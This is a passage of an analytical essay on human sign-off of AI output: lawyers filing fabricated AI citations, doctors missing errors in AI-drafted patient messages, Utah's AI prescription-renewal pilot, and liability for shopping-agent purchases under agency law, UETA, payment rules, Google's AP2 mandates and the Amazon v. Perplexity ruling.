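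Neither the growth nor the levelling off in cases shows how careful lawyers are, because nobody knows how many filings relied on AI research or how many of those somebody checked. More cases could mean that more lawyers use AI, that opponents and judges have learned to look for fakes, or that judges are more willing to write about them. If AI use is still rising, a steady count could mean that the error rate is falling. The database also omits fake citations that nobody noticed.

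### Why unchecked filings continue

The signer is clearly responsible in these cases, and the consequences can include public disgrace and a threat to his or her licence. If consequences were enough to make people check, this should be one of the safest uses of AI. But Cranford and Lunsford faced severe consequences and did not look up any of Reeves's citations. This use may still be safer than it looks, since the lawyers who check carefully because of Rule 11 do not appear in Charlotin's database.

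One possible reason is that lawyers expect not to be caught. In these rulings, they were caught quickly, because opposing lawyers have every reason to look up the cases cited against them. Avianca's lawyers reported the fakes after two weeks and Johnson's after eight days. Only fakes that somebody caught lead to rulings, but Butler Snow's response provides rare evidence about the rest. Butler Snow paid another firm to check more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings in cases involving the same lawyers, and 28 lawyers found no more fakes. The check covered only one group of lawyers at one large firm, but it suggests that the group had not filed many more fakes than the five already known.

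Small fines may also help explain why these cases continue. Most of the earlier fines that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama reviewed were between $500 and $5,000, and it reasoned that there would be fewer cases if fines and embarrassment worked. That argument is weaker without knowing how many filings lawyers draft with AI, because the number of cases could grow with use even if fines deter some lawyers. Not every court has abandoned small fines. On 6 May 2026, according to Charlotin, a federal court in California fined a lawyer $1,000 for one fabricated case and ordered further training and notice to the client and the bar.

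Bigger penalties also deter only people who know they are taking a risk. Schwartz had never used ChatGPT before and said he did not know it could invent a case, though Castel rejected his claim that he remained unaware of this until May. Cranford and Lunsford did not know that AI was involved. Reeves did know the risk, since he used ChatGPT against his firm's policy, and the threat of punishment did not deter him.

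The evidence for time pressure is mixed. Reeves sent one set of edits at about 2:45 on a Sunday morning, and Haringey Law Centre had few staff and a very large caseload. But Schwartz and LoDuca had obtained an extra month to write their brief. The Alabama motions concerned routine disputes, and the court found that even a spot check would have exposed the problem.

Fluent text helped the fake cases pass as real. Schwartz said they had convincing details, such as judges from the right courts and long descriptions of the facts. But fluent text is most likely to fool someone who skims. Castel called the legal analysis in *Varghese* "gibberish", and reading the first few passages would have shown that the story made no sense. Newer models probably write more convincing fakes, which would be harder to spot by reading, so looking up the case itself would matter more.

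The best-supported explanation for why these lawyers signed is that they trusted other people. LoDuca relied on an old colleague, Cranford on his supervisor, Lunsford on his whole team and Al-Haroun's solicitor on his client. This differs from automation bias, because LoDuca, Cranford and Lunsford did not know they were approving AI-generated text. A firm that trains its lawyers to distrust ChatGPT can still have this problem, because the text comes from a trusted person and looks like any other draft.

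England's regulators and the Bar Council had published warnings about invented cases by January 2024, but Sharp concluded that guidance alone was insufficient. She called on the people who run law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical measures, and said that courts would ask in future whether they had done so. Butler Snow promised to have every citation checked for existence, accuracy and relevance before filing. Such a rule requires the check whether or not the signer is suspicious.

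### Who else pays

The signer's penalty does not cover everyone's losses. Opponents have to search for cases that don't exist. Avianca never asked for its costs, but an earlier judge had ordered Forey and the law centre to pay Haringey council £2,000 each. Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, found that the party filing hallucinations is usually the plaintiff, so defendants probably do most of the extra searching.

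Clients can lose real arguments because their lawyer never looked for them. Johnson's opponent lost his three main lawyers, although the court saw no serious hardship because the state had other lawyers ready. The court also paused the case for 30 days, so Johnson had to wait too, even though he had exposed the false filings. Butler Snow promised not to charge the state for those filings or the investigation.

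The Butler Snow lawyers pointed out that genuine cases supported the same legal points as the nonexistent ones they had cited. The court called this "pure luck" and gave them no credit for it, because a lighter sanction would encourage lawyers who already felt sure of the law to rely on unverified AI. The opponent and the court had spent time looking for the nonexistent cases, although the argument for a lighter sanction is that nobody had misled the court about the law itself. The court's position is close to Walton's view that a correct result does not make the person who approved it its author.

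### Whether better research tools help

A more accurate tool could have prevented the trouble in *Mata*. Schwartz used ChatGPT because he lacked proper access to federal cases, and a system that cited only real cases would have given him either genuine support or none. Many legal research products now try to avoid false citations with retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software searches a database of legal sources and then writes an answer from what it finds.

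These products still make errors. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%. It also refers to *United States v. Farris*, a 2026 federal appeals court decision, on the same subject. If a lawyer asked such a tool ten separate questions and each answer had a 17% chance of containing a hallucination, the chance that all ten would be free of hallucinations would be about 16%. Products may have improved since those tests, but a lawyer could not safely skip the check at anything near these rates.

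AI tools that search a database of cases should invent fewer of them, but they can still misdescribe real ones. Many of the real cases cited in Al-Haroun's papers did not contain the quotations attributed to them or did not support the points for which his side cited them. A lawyer can detect an invented case by typing the citation into a free website, but has to read a real case to find out whether it has been misdescribed. People also make this sort of mistake without AI. In the appendix to the *Ayinde* judgment, the court wrote that the New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 each, when in fact they shared a single $5,000 penalty.

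Giving lawyers a good tool doesn't guarantee that they will use it. Butler Snow gave its lawyers Westlaw, a leading legal database, and added Westlaw's own AI product in January 2025, but Reeves used ChatGPT four months later. Some rule-makers have therefore set requirements for the filing itself. UNC Law Library reports that one state changed its court rules in 2026 to require filers to verify in their filings that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". Rule 11 already implies this requirement, but lawyers may be less likely to sign a specific statement without thinking about it.

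## Doctors who send replies drafted by AI

Some of the messages doctors send to patients now start as AI drafts. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, more than 100 health systems use generative AI to help clinicians with their inboxes. Unlike lawyers, who look up the cases their opponents cite, patients have little reason to doubt a message from their doctor and usually lack the training to check it.

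Patients message their doctors through portals, secure websites or apps linked to their health records. They ask about symptoms and test results, request refills and book appointments. Olsen (2026) reports in *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds* that patients wrote 153% more messages in 2025 than in 2020, while office visits also rose.

*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) describes how drafting worked at a university hospital in Groningen, the Netherlands, in 2024. An AI model classified each incoming message as general, results, medications or paperwork. A second model drafted a reply from the message, parts of the patient's record, such as allergies and current medicines, and a set of instructions for that category. The doctor saw the message and the draft, and chose to start from the draft or from a blank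 page. Review was mandatory, so the system did not let the doctor send the draft straight away, and the reply went out as the doctor's own.

Human approval ought to work well when doctors send replies drafted by AI, because a doctor can read every word of the draft and has the training to judge it. The office worker at the boiler firm never saw the rule behind the deletions.

### The errors doctors missed

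In a simulation published in 2025, Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to common patient messages. Four drafts contained significant errors. According to Medical Economics, one had a typo in the name of a medicine, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines, one overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

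In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, at least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error in the AI-drafted replies. On average, a doctor missed two-thirds of the four faulty drafts, and only one doctor corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts unedited.

These figures also show that editing a draft is weak evidence of having checked it. For each faulty draft, at least 13 doctors missed the error, but no more than nine sent the draft unedited. So at least four doctors per draft edited it and left the error in.

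Only five doctors noticed the error in the draft reply about the child. The draft gave generic information about stomach viruses, which may have been accurate. To find the error, a doctor had to go back to the parent's message and work out what was wrong with the child, but the draft made it seem as if that had already been done.

In a survey after the task, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less vigilant because most drafts were fine. The study was small, and the doctors may have taken less care than usual because nobody could be harmed. Every doctor worked from drafts, so the study cannot show how many would have missed the same signs when writing from scratch.

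Because the doctors caught so few errors, a better model would have helped even if they had stopped checking its drafts. By the formula applied to the recruiters, half as many errors in the drafts and no checking would have meant a quarter less expected harm.

### What happens in clinics

Clinicians at work use the drafts more selectively. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals in New York from October 2023 to August 2024. When the system offered a draft, they started from it 19.4% of the time. In Groningen, doctors started from the draft in 58% of 919 replies, but only 227 replies, about a quarter of the total, kept a tenth or more of the draft's wording.

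*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) summarises an earlier trial by Afshar and colleagues in which clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with few or no edits. Biro's figure of 35% to 45% is therefore probably too high for ordinary practice, where doctors can ignore a draft and write their own reply.

Doctors avoid many of the errors in AI drafts by not using most of the drafts. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) used an automated checker to look for errors in 1,570 drafts written for real messages at Stanford. Clinicians had used 132 of the drafts and discarded the rest. The discarded drafts contained 96% of the errors, but they also made up 92% of all the drafts, so clinicians may have avoided most of the errors by chance. Doctors will lose this protection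 if better drafts persuade them to use most of what the AI writes.

The drafts clinicians used had fewer errors, averaging 0.27 each compared with 0.69 in the discarded ones. Clinicians seem to have avoided drafts with obvious faults, such as the wrong patient's name or an incomplete answer. A few subtler errors, including failures to tell a patient to seek urgent care, were slightly more common in the drafts they used. This fits what Biro and colleagues found, but the differences were about one percentage point or less, which could mean only one or two messages among 132 drafts. The checker was also unreliable, agreeing exactly with a physician about which errors were present, if any, in only half of 100 drafts. Chen and colleagues counted errors in the drafts, so some may never have reached a patient.

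The time savings are small or absent. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports that the median response in New York took 331 seconds with a draft and 355 seconds without. The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that received no response, so clinicians had more text to look through. A later study at Columbia University's medical center found that clinicians replied 29.5% faster when they used the tool. But TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages do little for provider burnout* reports that overall response times rose by 8.6% after the tool arrived and after-hours work did not meaningfully fall.

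The Groningen figures help to explain this. Doctors who made real use of a draft took a median of 53 seconds before they began their reply, compared with 34 seconds for those who started from a blank page. They then wrote faster, so the total times were almost the same, at 153 and 157 seconds. Reading the draft took up most of the time saved on typing. A hospital that bought the tool to save time will be tempted to cut that reading, which is the safety check.

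*Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study by Poursoltan and colleagues of how doctors spend their editing time. Messages about clinical interpretations took the most time each, but scheduling edits took the most time in total because they were so frequent. Software with access to the appointment calendar could probably handle many of the scheduling edits, which would leave doctors more time for clinical questions.

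Doctors can also save effort by telling the model what to change instead of editing the text themselves. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, tested this with nine ophthalmologists who answered 144 questions about cataract surgery. Giving instructions took less effort than editing directly, but it was less precise and introduced errors. The doctors often had to adapt generic answers to local practice and to what patients expected.

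These field studies measured use, time or errors in drafts, and did not track harm to patients. The closest estimate of harm in Hu and colleagues' review comes from a 2024 oncology study by Chen, Guevara and others (a different Chen), who had GPT-4 answer 100 hypothetical patient messages. About 7% of the drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. Current models may do better.

In 2026, Dartmouth researchers compared drafts from several AI models, including versions of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, with what clinicians had written. TechTarget's *AI patient portal message may increase clinicians' cognitive burden* reports that models not adapted to the task tended to over-diagnose and rarely asked the patient a follow-up question. A medically accurate reply can still leave out the question that would have revealed an emergency.

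### California's disclosure law

The patient sees the doctor's name and may assume the doctor wrote the message. California's AB 3030, enacted in September 2024, requires health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices to disclose when generative AI has produced a message about a patient's clinical information (California Legislature, 2024). The message must also explain how to contact a human. The law does not cover messages about scheduling or billing, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2024).

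The law exempts any message that a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed". Lawmakers added this exemption by amendment (Medical Board of California, 2024). It covers the usual practice, in which a clinician reviews everything before it goes out.

The exemption would not protect a doctor who sends a draft without opening it. A doctor who skims is harder to classify, because skimming is arguably reading but may fall short of review. The phrase sets no standard for how well the provider must review. The doctors in Biro's simulation who edited a faulty draft but left its error in had read and reviewed it in any ordinary sense. On that reading, the law would not require disclosure for a badly checked message, and a California clinic could have sent a parent the advice about stomach viruses without any.

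Carolyn Metnick of the law firm Sheppard Mullin reports a concern that the exemption could give patients a false sense of security, and advises providers not to let review become a formality. Hospitals can partly detect this from the record system's logs, which the Groningen researchers used to measure how long doctors spent before starting a reply and before sending it. If a doctor sent a long draft three seconds after opening it, a regulator could reasonably conclude from the log that no review took place, but could not tell from it whether a doctor who took a minute had thought about the patient.

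A good argument for the exemption is that a doctor who rewrites a draft has written the message. Most of the Groningen replies kept little of the AI's wording, so labeling them as AI-generated would have been misleading. Disclosure may also make patients slightly less satisfied with a reply, as it did in a survey experiment by Cavalier and colleagues that Hu and colleagues describe. The patients in that experiment still preferred the AI-drafted replies to those that doctors had written.

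Patients seem to want both review and disclosure. TechTarget's *What patients want in AI-drafted patient portal messages* describes interviews with 40 patients at an academic medical center. Nearly all insisted that a clinician review each draft, and most also wanted to know when AI had written it. TechTarget's *What do patients think of AI in patient portal messages?* reports a survey of 1,185 patients, in which 57.4% preferred a faster AI reply to a logistical question, but 63.1% would wait for a professional to answer a medical one. California's exemption gives patients either review or disclosure. A label saying that AI drafted the message and a named doctor reviewed it would give them both, and remain accurate however carefully the doctor had read the draft.

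### Who answers for a harmful message

Suppose a parent follows the advice about stomach viruses and the child ends up in intensive care. The parents will first blame the doctor whose name is on the message. That is mostly fair, because the doctor had the parent's description of the symptoms, knew what they could mean, and could have discarded the draft. The operators at Three Mile Island had a misleading gauge, while this doctor could be misled only by how fluent the draft was.

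A doctor could comply with AB 3030 and still send this message. Under the law, the state's medical boards deal with doctors who violate its disclosure rules, but a doctor who reviewed the draft doesn't have to disclose anything. The parents' complaint would be about the medical advice, which would have been just as dangerous if the doctor had written it.

The hospital chose the tool, and it decides how many messages each doctor must answer and how much time they have for them. If it counts on drafts to speed up replies, it shares responsibility when doctors skim those drafts. It also knows more than any one doctor about how the tool performs, because it can compare drafts with sent replies across thousands of messages.

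In Groningen, a team of medical and technical experts wrote the AI's instructions for drafting replies, and Epic, which supplied the record system, chose the four message categories. The doctors could not see the instructions, and an agreement with Epic prevents the researchers from publishing them. A doctor there could therefore justify the final wording of a reply but could not explain why the draft had left something out. In Bovens's terms, the patient can question the doctor, but only the hospital's experts and Epic can answer for the draft.

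The hospital treated the tool as outside Europe's medical device rules because it was meant to reduce administrative work and did not provide clinical decision support. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues add that the responsible clinician always reviews the output. This classification makes sense for a message about paperwork, but it is less convincing for a draft that tells a parent what is probably wrong with a child, especially if doctors miss most of the errors in such drafts.

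It may be fairest to divide responsibility according to who could most easily have prevented the error. A vendor or hospital could check medicine names against the patient's medication list and keep the vaccine guidance up to date, so a doctor should not be the main safeguard against those two errors. Recognising the blood clot and the child's ketoacidosis depended on clinical judgement, so the doctor is more accountable for those errors. A hospital could add an automated check for urgent symptoms, but the Stanford checker found 58% of the specific errors a physician had identified, and more than half of its warnings were for errors the physician had not found. Doctors who received that many false alarms would probably start to ignore them.

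The researchers who interviewed the 40 patients recommend that hospitals set up a "responsibility pathway" for the content of AI-drafted messages. This would settle in advance who investigates a complaint about a draft, but it would not bind a court. Experiments suggest that the way a radiologist uses AI affects how mock jurors assign fault.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing an arrangement in which doctors would eventually stop approving each decision. In January 2026, the state began a pilot with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions at patients' request. State and federal laws technically do not allow this, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived its requirements and the Food and Drug Administration signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

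The AI can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed provider has already prescribed the medicine. Fortune (2026) reports that the pilot covers 190 common medicines and excludes injectables and drugs for pain or ADHD. A doctor must review the first 250 renewals in each category of medicine before the AI can handle that category on its own. After that, doctors will check a random 10% of renewals.

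In May, the state published results from the first five months. According to TechTarget, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. The doctors who reviewed its recommendations agreed with 91% of them. In January, Doctronic had said its system matched clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time, though the two figures may not measure the same thing.

At the rates in these results, the AI would recommend renewal for 720 of every 1,000 requests, and a doctor would dispute about 65 of those recommendations. If that rate of disagreement continued after the AI began to work independently, a 10% sample would include six or seven of the disputed renewals, and the other 58 or so would go ahead. Some of those might be sensible, since a disagreement does not show that the doctor was right.

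The true rate of bad recommendations could also be higher than 9%. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and that Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the recommendations. Even if they had no wish to please their employer, they may have accepted some bad recommendations, as Biro's doctors accepted bad drafts. The state has begun an independent review. When Fierce Healthcare reported the results, the pilot was still in its first phase, with doctors reviewing the recommendations, so the results cannot show how safe the system is without doctors.

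Once the AI works independently, no person will decide at renewal whether the patient should keep taking the medicine. A clinician will have chosen it originally, and the state and Doctronic agreed which medicines the AI may renew. But the patient's health may have changed since the first prescription, and the AI may not have that information. In its *Policy Memorandum* of May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to make access to the patient's existing health record a condition of the pilot.

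Doctronic says it carries a malpractice policy that covers the AI and holds it to the same legal standards as a doctor. If the policy works as described, an injured patient would have someone to claim compensation from, which is one of the ways Matthias suggested to handle losses that are no one's fault. The company also has doctors available to answer questions from patients and pharmacists. These doctors could explain a prescription renewal afterwards, though they would not have made the decision themselves.

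A doctor who renewed prescriptions carelessly could face discipline for unprofessional conduct. But according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), Utah has agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to its contract, which includes safety and privacy protections. A harmful renewal that complied with the contract might therefore lead to an insurance payment without anyone having to justify the decision to a professional body.

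## Purchases made by shopping agents

A shopping agent is software that finds products and pays for them on someone's behalf. Suppose a user tells one to buy running shoes for under $120. She doesn't mention her size, so the agent takes a size 8 from her last shoe order, which was a gift for her sister. It finds a pair reduced to $115 in a final sale and buys it. The user wears a 9½, and the retailer does not take back sale items. The agent obeyed her instruction, but she never approved that pair.

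### If the agent were a human assistant

The law of agency covers people who act for others. US judges often follow the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a 2006 summary of the case law by the American Law Institute. It describes three ways an assistant's purchase could bind the user.

The assistant has actual authority if he reasonably believes, from what the user has said or done, that she wants him to do what he is doing. An assistant who had seen only the one shoe order might reasonably believe she took a size 8. But a careful assistant would have realised he was guessing, and would have asked her or chosen a pair she could send back. Keeping to the price limit doesn't settle whether he had authority, because an instruction means what a sensible listener would take it to mean, and people who ask for running shoes want shoes that fit.

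Apparent authority protects the retailer if it reasonably believes that the assistant may buy for the user and that belief comes from something she did, such as naming him as a buyer on her account. The retailer could not know that the assistant had guessed the size, so the user would owe the $115 even if he had no actual authority. She could then try to recover the money from him, because an agent who exceeds his authority is liable to the person he acts for.

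Ratification is approval after the event. If the user went running in the shoes, she would probably have ratified the purchase, because people do not normally use goods they mean to reject. Under the Restatement, a ratification generally does not bind someone who was unaware of the material facts, so she could not ratify the wrong size before she knew about it, although she could click an Approve button without knowing.

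Agency law is hard to apply to software. Under the Restatement, a computer program cannot be a legal agent and is only an instrument of its user. A program has no money to repay the user, and it is unclear what it would mean for a program to "reasonably believe" that she wanted a size 8. A court could ask whether a sensible assistant would have drawn that conclusion from the same order history, but the court would then be judging the designer's work.

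The company that provides the software is a legal person, so it could in principle be the user's agent. But it would have to agree to act for her and under her control, and it can write terms that say it has not agreed to this. Unless she can hold the provider to its contract or show that the software was a defective product, she is worse off than with a human assistant, because she still owes the retailer but has no assistant to sue.

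### Contracts that no person has read

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999, is in force in every US state except New York, which has its own statute. Under Section 14, the "electronic agents" of two parties can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed the agents' actions. A user therefore can't get out of a purchase just by proving that she never saw the basket. In their official comments, the drafters call an electronic agent a tool and say that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. They also foresaw that AI might let such programs act autonomously, and left courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent.

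Section 10 lets an individual undo an error she made while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if that agent gave her no opportunity to prevent or correct it. She must notify the other party promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have benefited from them. The parties cannot waive this rule by contract, so a "final sale" label would not take away her right to undo the purchase.

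The rule was written for a person who types 10 instead of 1 into a retailer's website. In the shoe case, the user's own software made the mistake. The retailer's checkout probably also displayed the size before the order went through, which gave the software a chance to correct it. If the retailer had supplied the shopping agent, the user would have been dealing with someone else's electronic agent and would have a stronger argument, but she would still have to show that the error was hers.

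When Section 10 does not help, the ordinary law of mistake applies. If only the buyer was mistaken, the buyer usually has to show that the seller knew or should have known about the mistake, or that enforcing the contract would be grossly unfair. An order for one pair of size 8 shoes would not have alerted the seller to a mistake.

### When a payment counts as unauthorised

The user might instead dispute the payment. The Truth in Lending Act limits her liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50. Use is unauthorised only if the person who used the card had no "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder received no benefit. Since she gave the agent her card to buy shoes, the card issuer would have a good argument that the agent had at least apparent authority. The Act also lets her dispute a charge for goods that were not delivered as agreed, but the retailer sent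 what the agent ordered.

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E, which implements it, cover debit cards and bank transfers. A user whose card is stolen loses at most $50 if she tells the bank within two business days of learning of the theft, and at most $500 if she takes longer. She can lose more if she does not report unauthorised transfers on her statement for over 60 days. But under Regulation E, a transfer is not unauthorised if she gave the person who made it her card or login details. According to the official commentary, if that person exceeds the authority she gave, she is "fully liable" until she tells the bank that the person may no longer make transfers.

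| Rule | How it applies to the shoes | Who probably bears the $115 |
|---|---|---|
| Agency law, with a human assistant | Apparent authority binds the user | The user, who may recover it from the assistant |
| UETA, Section 14 | Software can form a contract that nobody reviewed | The user |
| UETA, Section 10 | Covers the user's own errors, not clearly her software's | The user, unless a court reads the rule broadly |
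| Truth in Lending Act | She gave the agent her card to buy shoes | The user |
| Regulation E | She gave the agent access to her account | The user |

These are predictions from the texts, and a court could disagree. Congress wrote the payment rules mainly with theft and fraud in mind, and they protect the user better against a stranger who steals her card than against software that misunderstands her, even though she approves neither purchase. Lawmakers can choose differently, as the European Union did in its Consumer Rights Directive, which gives most online buyers 14 days to withdraw from a purchase without a reason. A European user could normally return the shoes, whoever chose them.

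### Google's payment mandates

Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 as a common way for agents to pay retailers. It has since contributed the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association for authentication standards, where members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group working on payments. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes the current version.

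The protocol relies on mandates, which are digitally signed records of what an agent may do. The retailer receives a Checkout Mandate covering the goods, and the companies that handle the payment receive a Payment Mandate covering the money. Each mandate can be open, which gives the agent a standing instruction with limits, or closed, which gives it permission for one basket.

| | Open: a standing instruction | Closed: one basket |
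|---|---|---|
| Checkout Mandate | Which retailers the agent may use, and which items it may buy in what quantity | The retailer's signed checkout and a code computed from it |
| Payment Mandate | Limits such as a price range, permitted payees and cards, dates, or a total budget | The exact amount, payee and payment method, and the same code |

The shared code ties the payment to the basket, so nobody can take a permission to pay for shoes and use it for something else. An open mandate also specifies the agent's cryptographic key, which stops other software from using the mandate.

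When the user is present, she sees the finished basket and signs the closed mandates. If she will be absent, she signs open mandates beforehand, and the agent later signs the closed ones. Either way, the screen that asks for her consent must run on ordinary code, without a language model. The retailer and payment companies then use ordinary code to check whether the basket falls within her limits.

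If our shoe buyer had been present, she could have noticed the size. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes a sample basket in which the retailer's checkout for a pair of sneakers lists the size, price and return policy. She might still have approved the purchase, as most of Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands.

When she is absent, an open Payment Mandate can easily control the price by setting a maximum of $120. "Running shoes that fit" is harder to enforce. Version 0.2 defines only two kinds of limit for an open Checkout Mandate: a list of permitted retailers and a list of acceptable products, identified by product code. It has no built-in limit for sizes or return policies, although developers can add new kinds. If the agent left out the product list, a $115 toaster from a permitted retailer would also pass. The agent could instead draw up a list of acceptable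 shoes for her to sign, but that list could include the size 8 pair.

The sample open mandate shows how she could miss this. Its product title is "SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold", and the size appears only in the product code. The title includes "Women's 9" only once the retailer produces the closed checkout, which an absent user does not see before the purchase.

The documentation requires the agent to repeat back what it thinks the user wants, and the user to confirm it before leaving. It also lets a retailer ask her to return if the request does not identify a specific product. Reading back "running shoes, under $120" would not have helped, because that is what she said. Yan's experiment also gives reason to doubt that people will write good limits in advance.

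### What a mandate proves

If the signatures and codes match, the mandates are strong evidence that a consent screen showed a particular basket or set of limits, that someone authenticated, perhaps with a fingerprint, and that nobody altered the record afterwards. AP2 describes them as evidence of what the user and the other parties saw. They provide more evidence than Farrag and Saber found in the documented logs of coding agents. If a user set a limit of $120, a retailer could not charge her $150 and claim that she had agreed to it, and she could not deny having set the limit.

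The record cannot show whether the user read the screen or realised what it left out, because her fingerprint looks the same whether or not she checked the product codes. In one of the two arrangements that the documentation allows, the company that provides the agent obtains her consent and signs with its own key, so everyone else has to trust that it asked her properly.

A valid mandate could weaken her position in a dispute. She might otherwise argue that the agent had misunderstood her, but the retailer could use the mandate to show that the size 8 shoes were within limits she had signed, although she understood no more than she would have without it. According to the AP2 documentation, the protocol's purpose is to supply evidence that helps payment networks establish liability; the protocol itself does not determine who pays.

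EMVCo, the technical body behind the EMV card payment specifications, has published a draft framework for "Intent Services", which would let retailers and card companies look up a shared record of what a consumer had authorised. This would be useful for recurring purchases or a budget spread over several orders. But the record would include a consumer's intent only as the limits she had authorised. It would not show that the user in our example intended to buy shoes she could run in, because nobody had entered that requirement.

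### Whose permission the agent needs

A retailer may refuse to deal with a shopping agent. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over an assistant built into its Comet web browser. When users told it to, the assistant logged into their password-protected Amazon accounts, browsed and bought things. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon alleged that the assistant did not identify itself as an AI agent and that its use broke Amazon's terms of service.

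The case depended on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar California statute. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney temporarily barred Perplexity's assistant from Amazon. She found that Amazon had not authorised the access, regardless of what its customers had permitted. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that she relied on *Power Ventures*, an earlier case in which Facebook users had let another company into their accounts and Facebook had told that company to stop.

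Amazon has a reasonable argument that a customer's permission should not be enough, because a customer who can lend a friend her password still cannot waive the shop's rules. Amazon also said the assistant posed security risks. Perplexity replied that Amazon was protecting its advertising, because AI agents "don't have eyeballs to see" it, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

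On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the ban. It held that Amazon was unlikely to succeed because Perplexity did not "access" Amazon's computers in the sense of either statute; the users did, with the help of Perplexity's tool. The court reached this conclusion even though the assistant depends on Perplexity's servers, which receive its screenshots and return instructions for navigating the site, according to a passage of the opinion quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026).

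The Ninth Circuit was the first federal appeals court to rule on AI agents under the CFAA, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute and the ACLU had urged the court to reject Amazon's broader reading of the laws, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on 10 September. The case now returns to the lower court.

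The ruling on Perplexity's shopping agent concerned two statutes at an early stage of one case, so it is narrower than the claim in Rijo's *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (2026) that retailers "now face agent traffic no statute lets them bar". Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) stresses that the court decided on the facts presented. An agent that ran without the user's browser might fare worse. Under the ruling, the maker of an agent like Perplexity's is probably not committing computer hacking when a customer uses it, but the customer's permission does not count as Amazon's. A retailer may still have claims under its terms of service, or may close the customer's account.

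If the shoe buyer is the one who accesses the shop through her agent, as the ruling implies, it is harder for her to say that someone else did the shopping. The court was interpreting one word in anti-hacking laws, so it did not decide who counts as the author of a purchase. But the court, like the comments to UETA, treated the agent as the user's tool, and on that view she is the nearest person to hold responsible.

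Some companies hope to avoid the conflict by recording permission from both the customer and the business. The Paypers' *Meta and Sierra develop AI agent protocol* describes a planned standard that would let customers choose whether an agent can only read their account or also make changes to it, and let businesses limit what agents can do. The standard may later cover payments. An agent with both permissions could still make a mistake, such as buying the wrong size.

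### Refunds and loss caps instead of an author

The decision to buy non-returnable size 8 shoes did not come from anyone's judgement. The user never considered the size, and the designer who let the agent learn sizes from old orders did not know about the user's sister. But if somebody reimburses the user's $115, she can buy another pair and probably won't care whose decision it was.

A company could offer such refunds cheaply. Suppose an agent gets 2% of its purchases wrong, the average price is $115, and buyers can return half of the mistaken purchases. Refunding the rest in full would cost an average of $1.15 per purchase (2% × 50% × $115). Asking an employee to find out what each user had meant would cost far more. Halving the errors would cut the cost to about 58 cents, so accuracy matters here, as the rival view predicts, and it matters more than whether users understand the agent.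 A few people would claim refunds for shoes they simply no longer liked, but the company could limit how often each customer may claim.

Spending limits work similarly. The documentation for Google's protocol, AP2, assumes that nobody can fully prevent attackers from manipulating an agent with hidden instructions, and that agents will sometimes choose badly. The protocol relies on the user's limits to keep the worst outcome "strictly bounded". With a $120 limit, a user knows roughly the most that one purchase can cost her, even if nobody has predicted every mistake the agent could make.

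It still matters who pays for the refund. The company behind the agent has little reason to stop treating gifts as evidence of the user's size if the retailer pays, even though the retailer shipped exactly what the agent ordered. Having the company pay for refunds would give it a reason to fix the problem. Some existing schemes protect the seller. The Paypers' *Ant International expands AMP, partners with Visa* mentions a money-back guarantee that covers merchants against risks specific to agents. The guarantee may persuade shops to accept orders from agents, but it doesn't help customers whose shoes don't fit.

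Refunds and spending caps don't work when a purchase does far more harm than its price reflects. An agent that buys a recalled child seat for $60 stays within a $120 limit, and a refund does not help a child injured in the seat. The same is true of a cheap medicine that interacts badly with another, or a flight that arrives the day after a funeral. The person harmed may also be someone who never used the agent and has no refund to claim.

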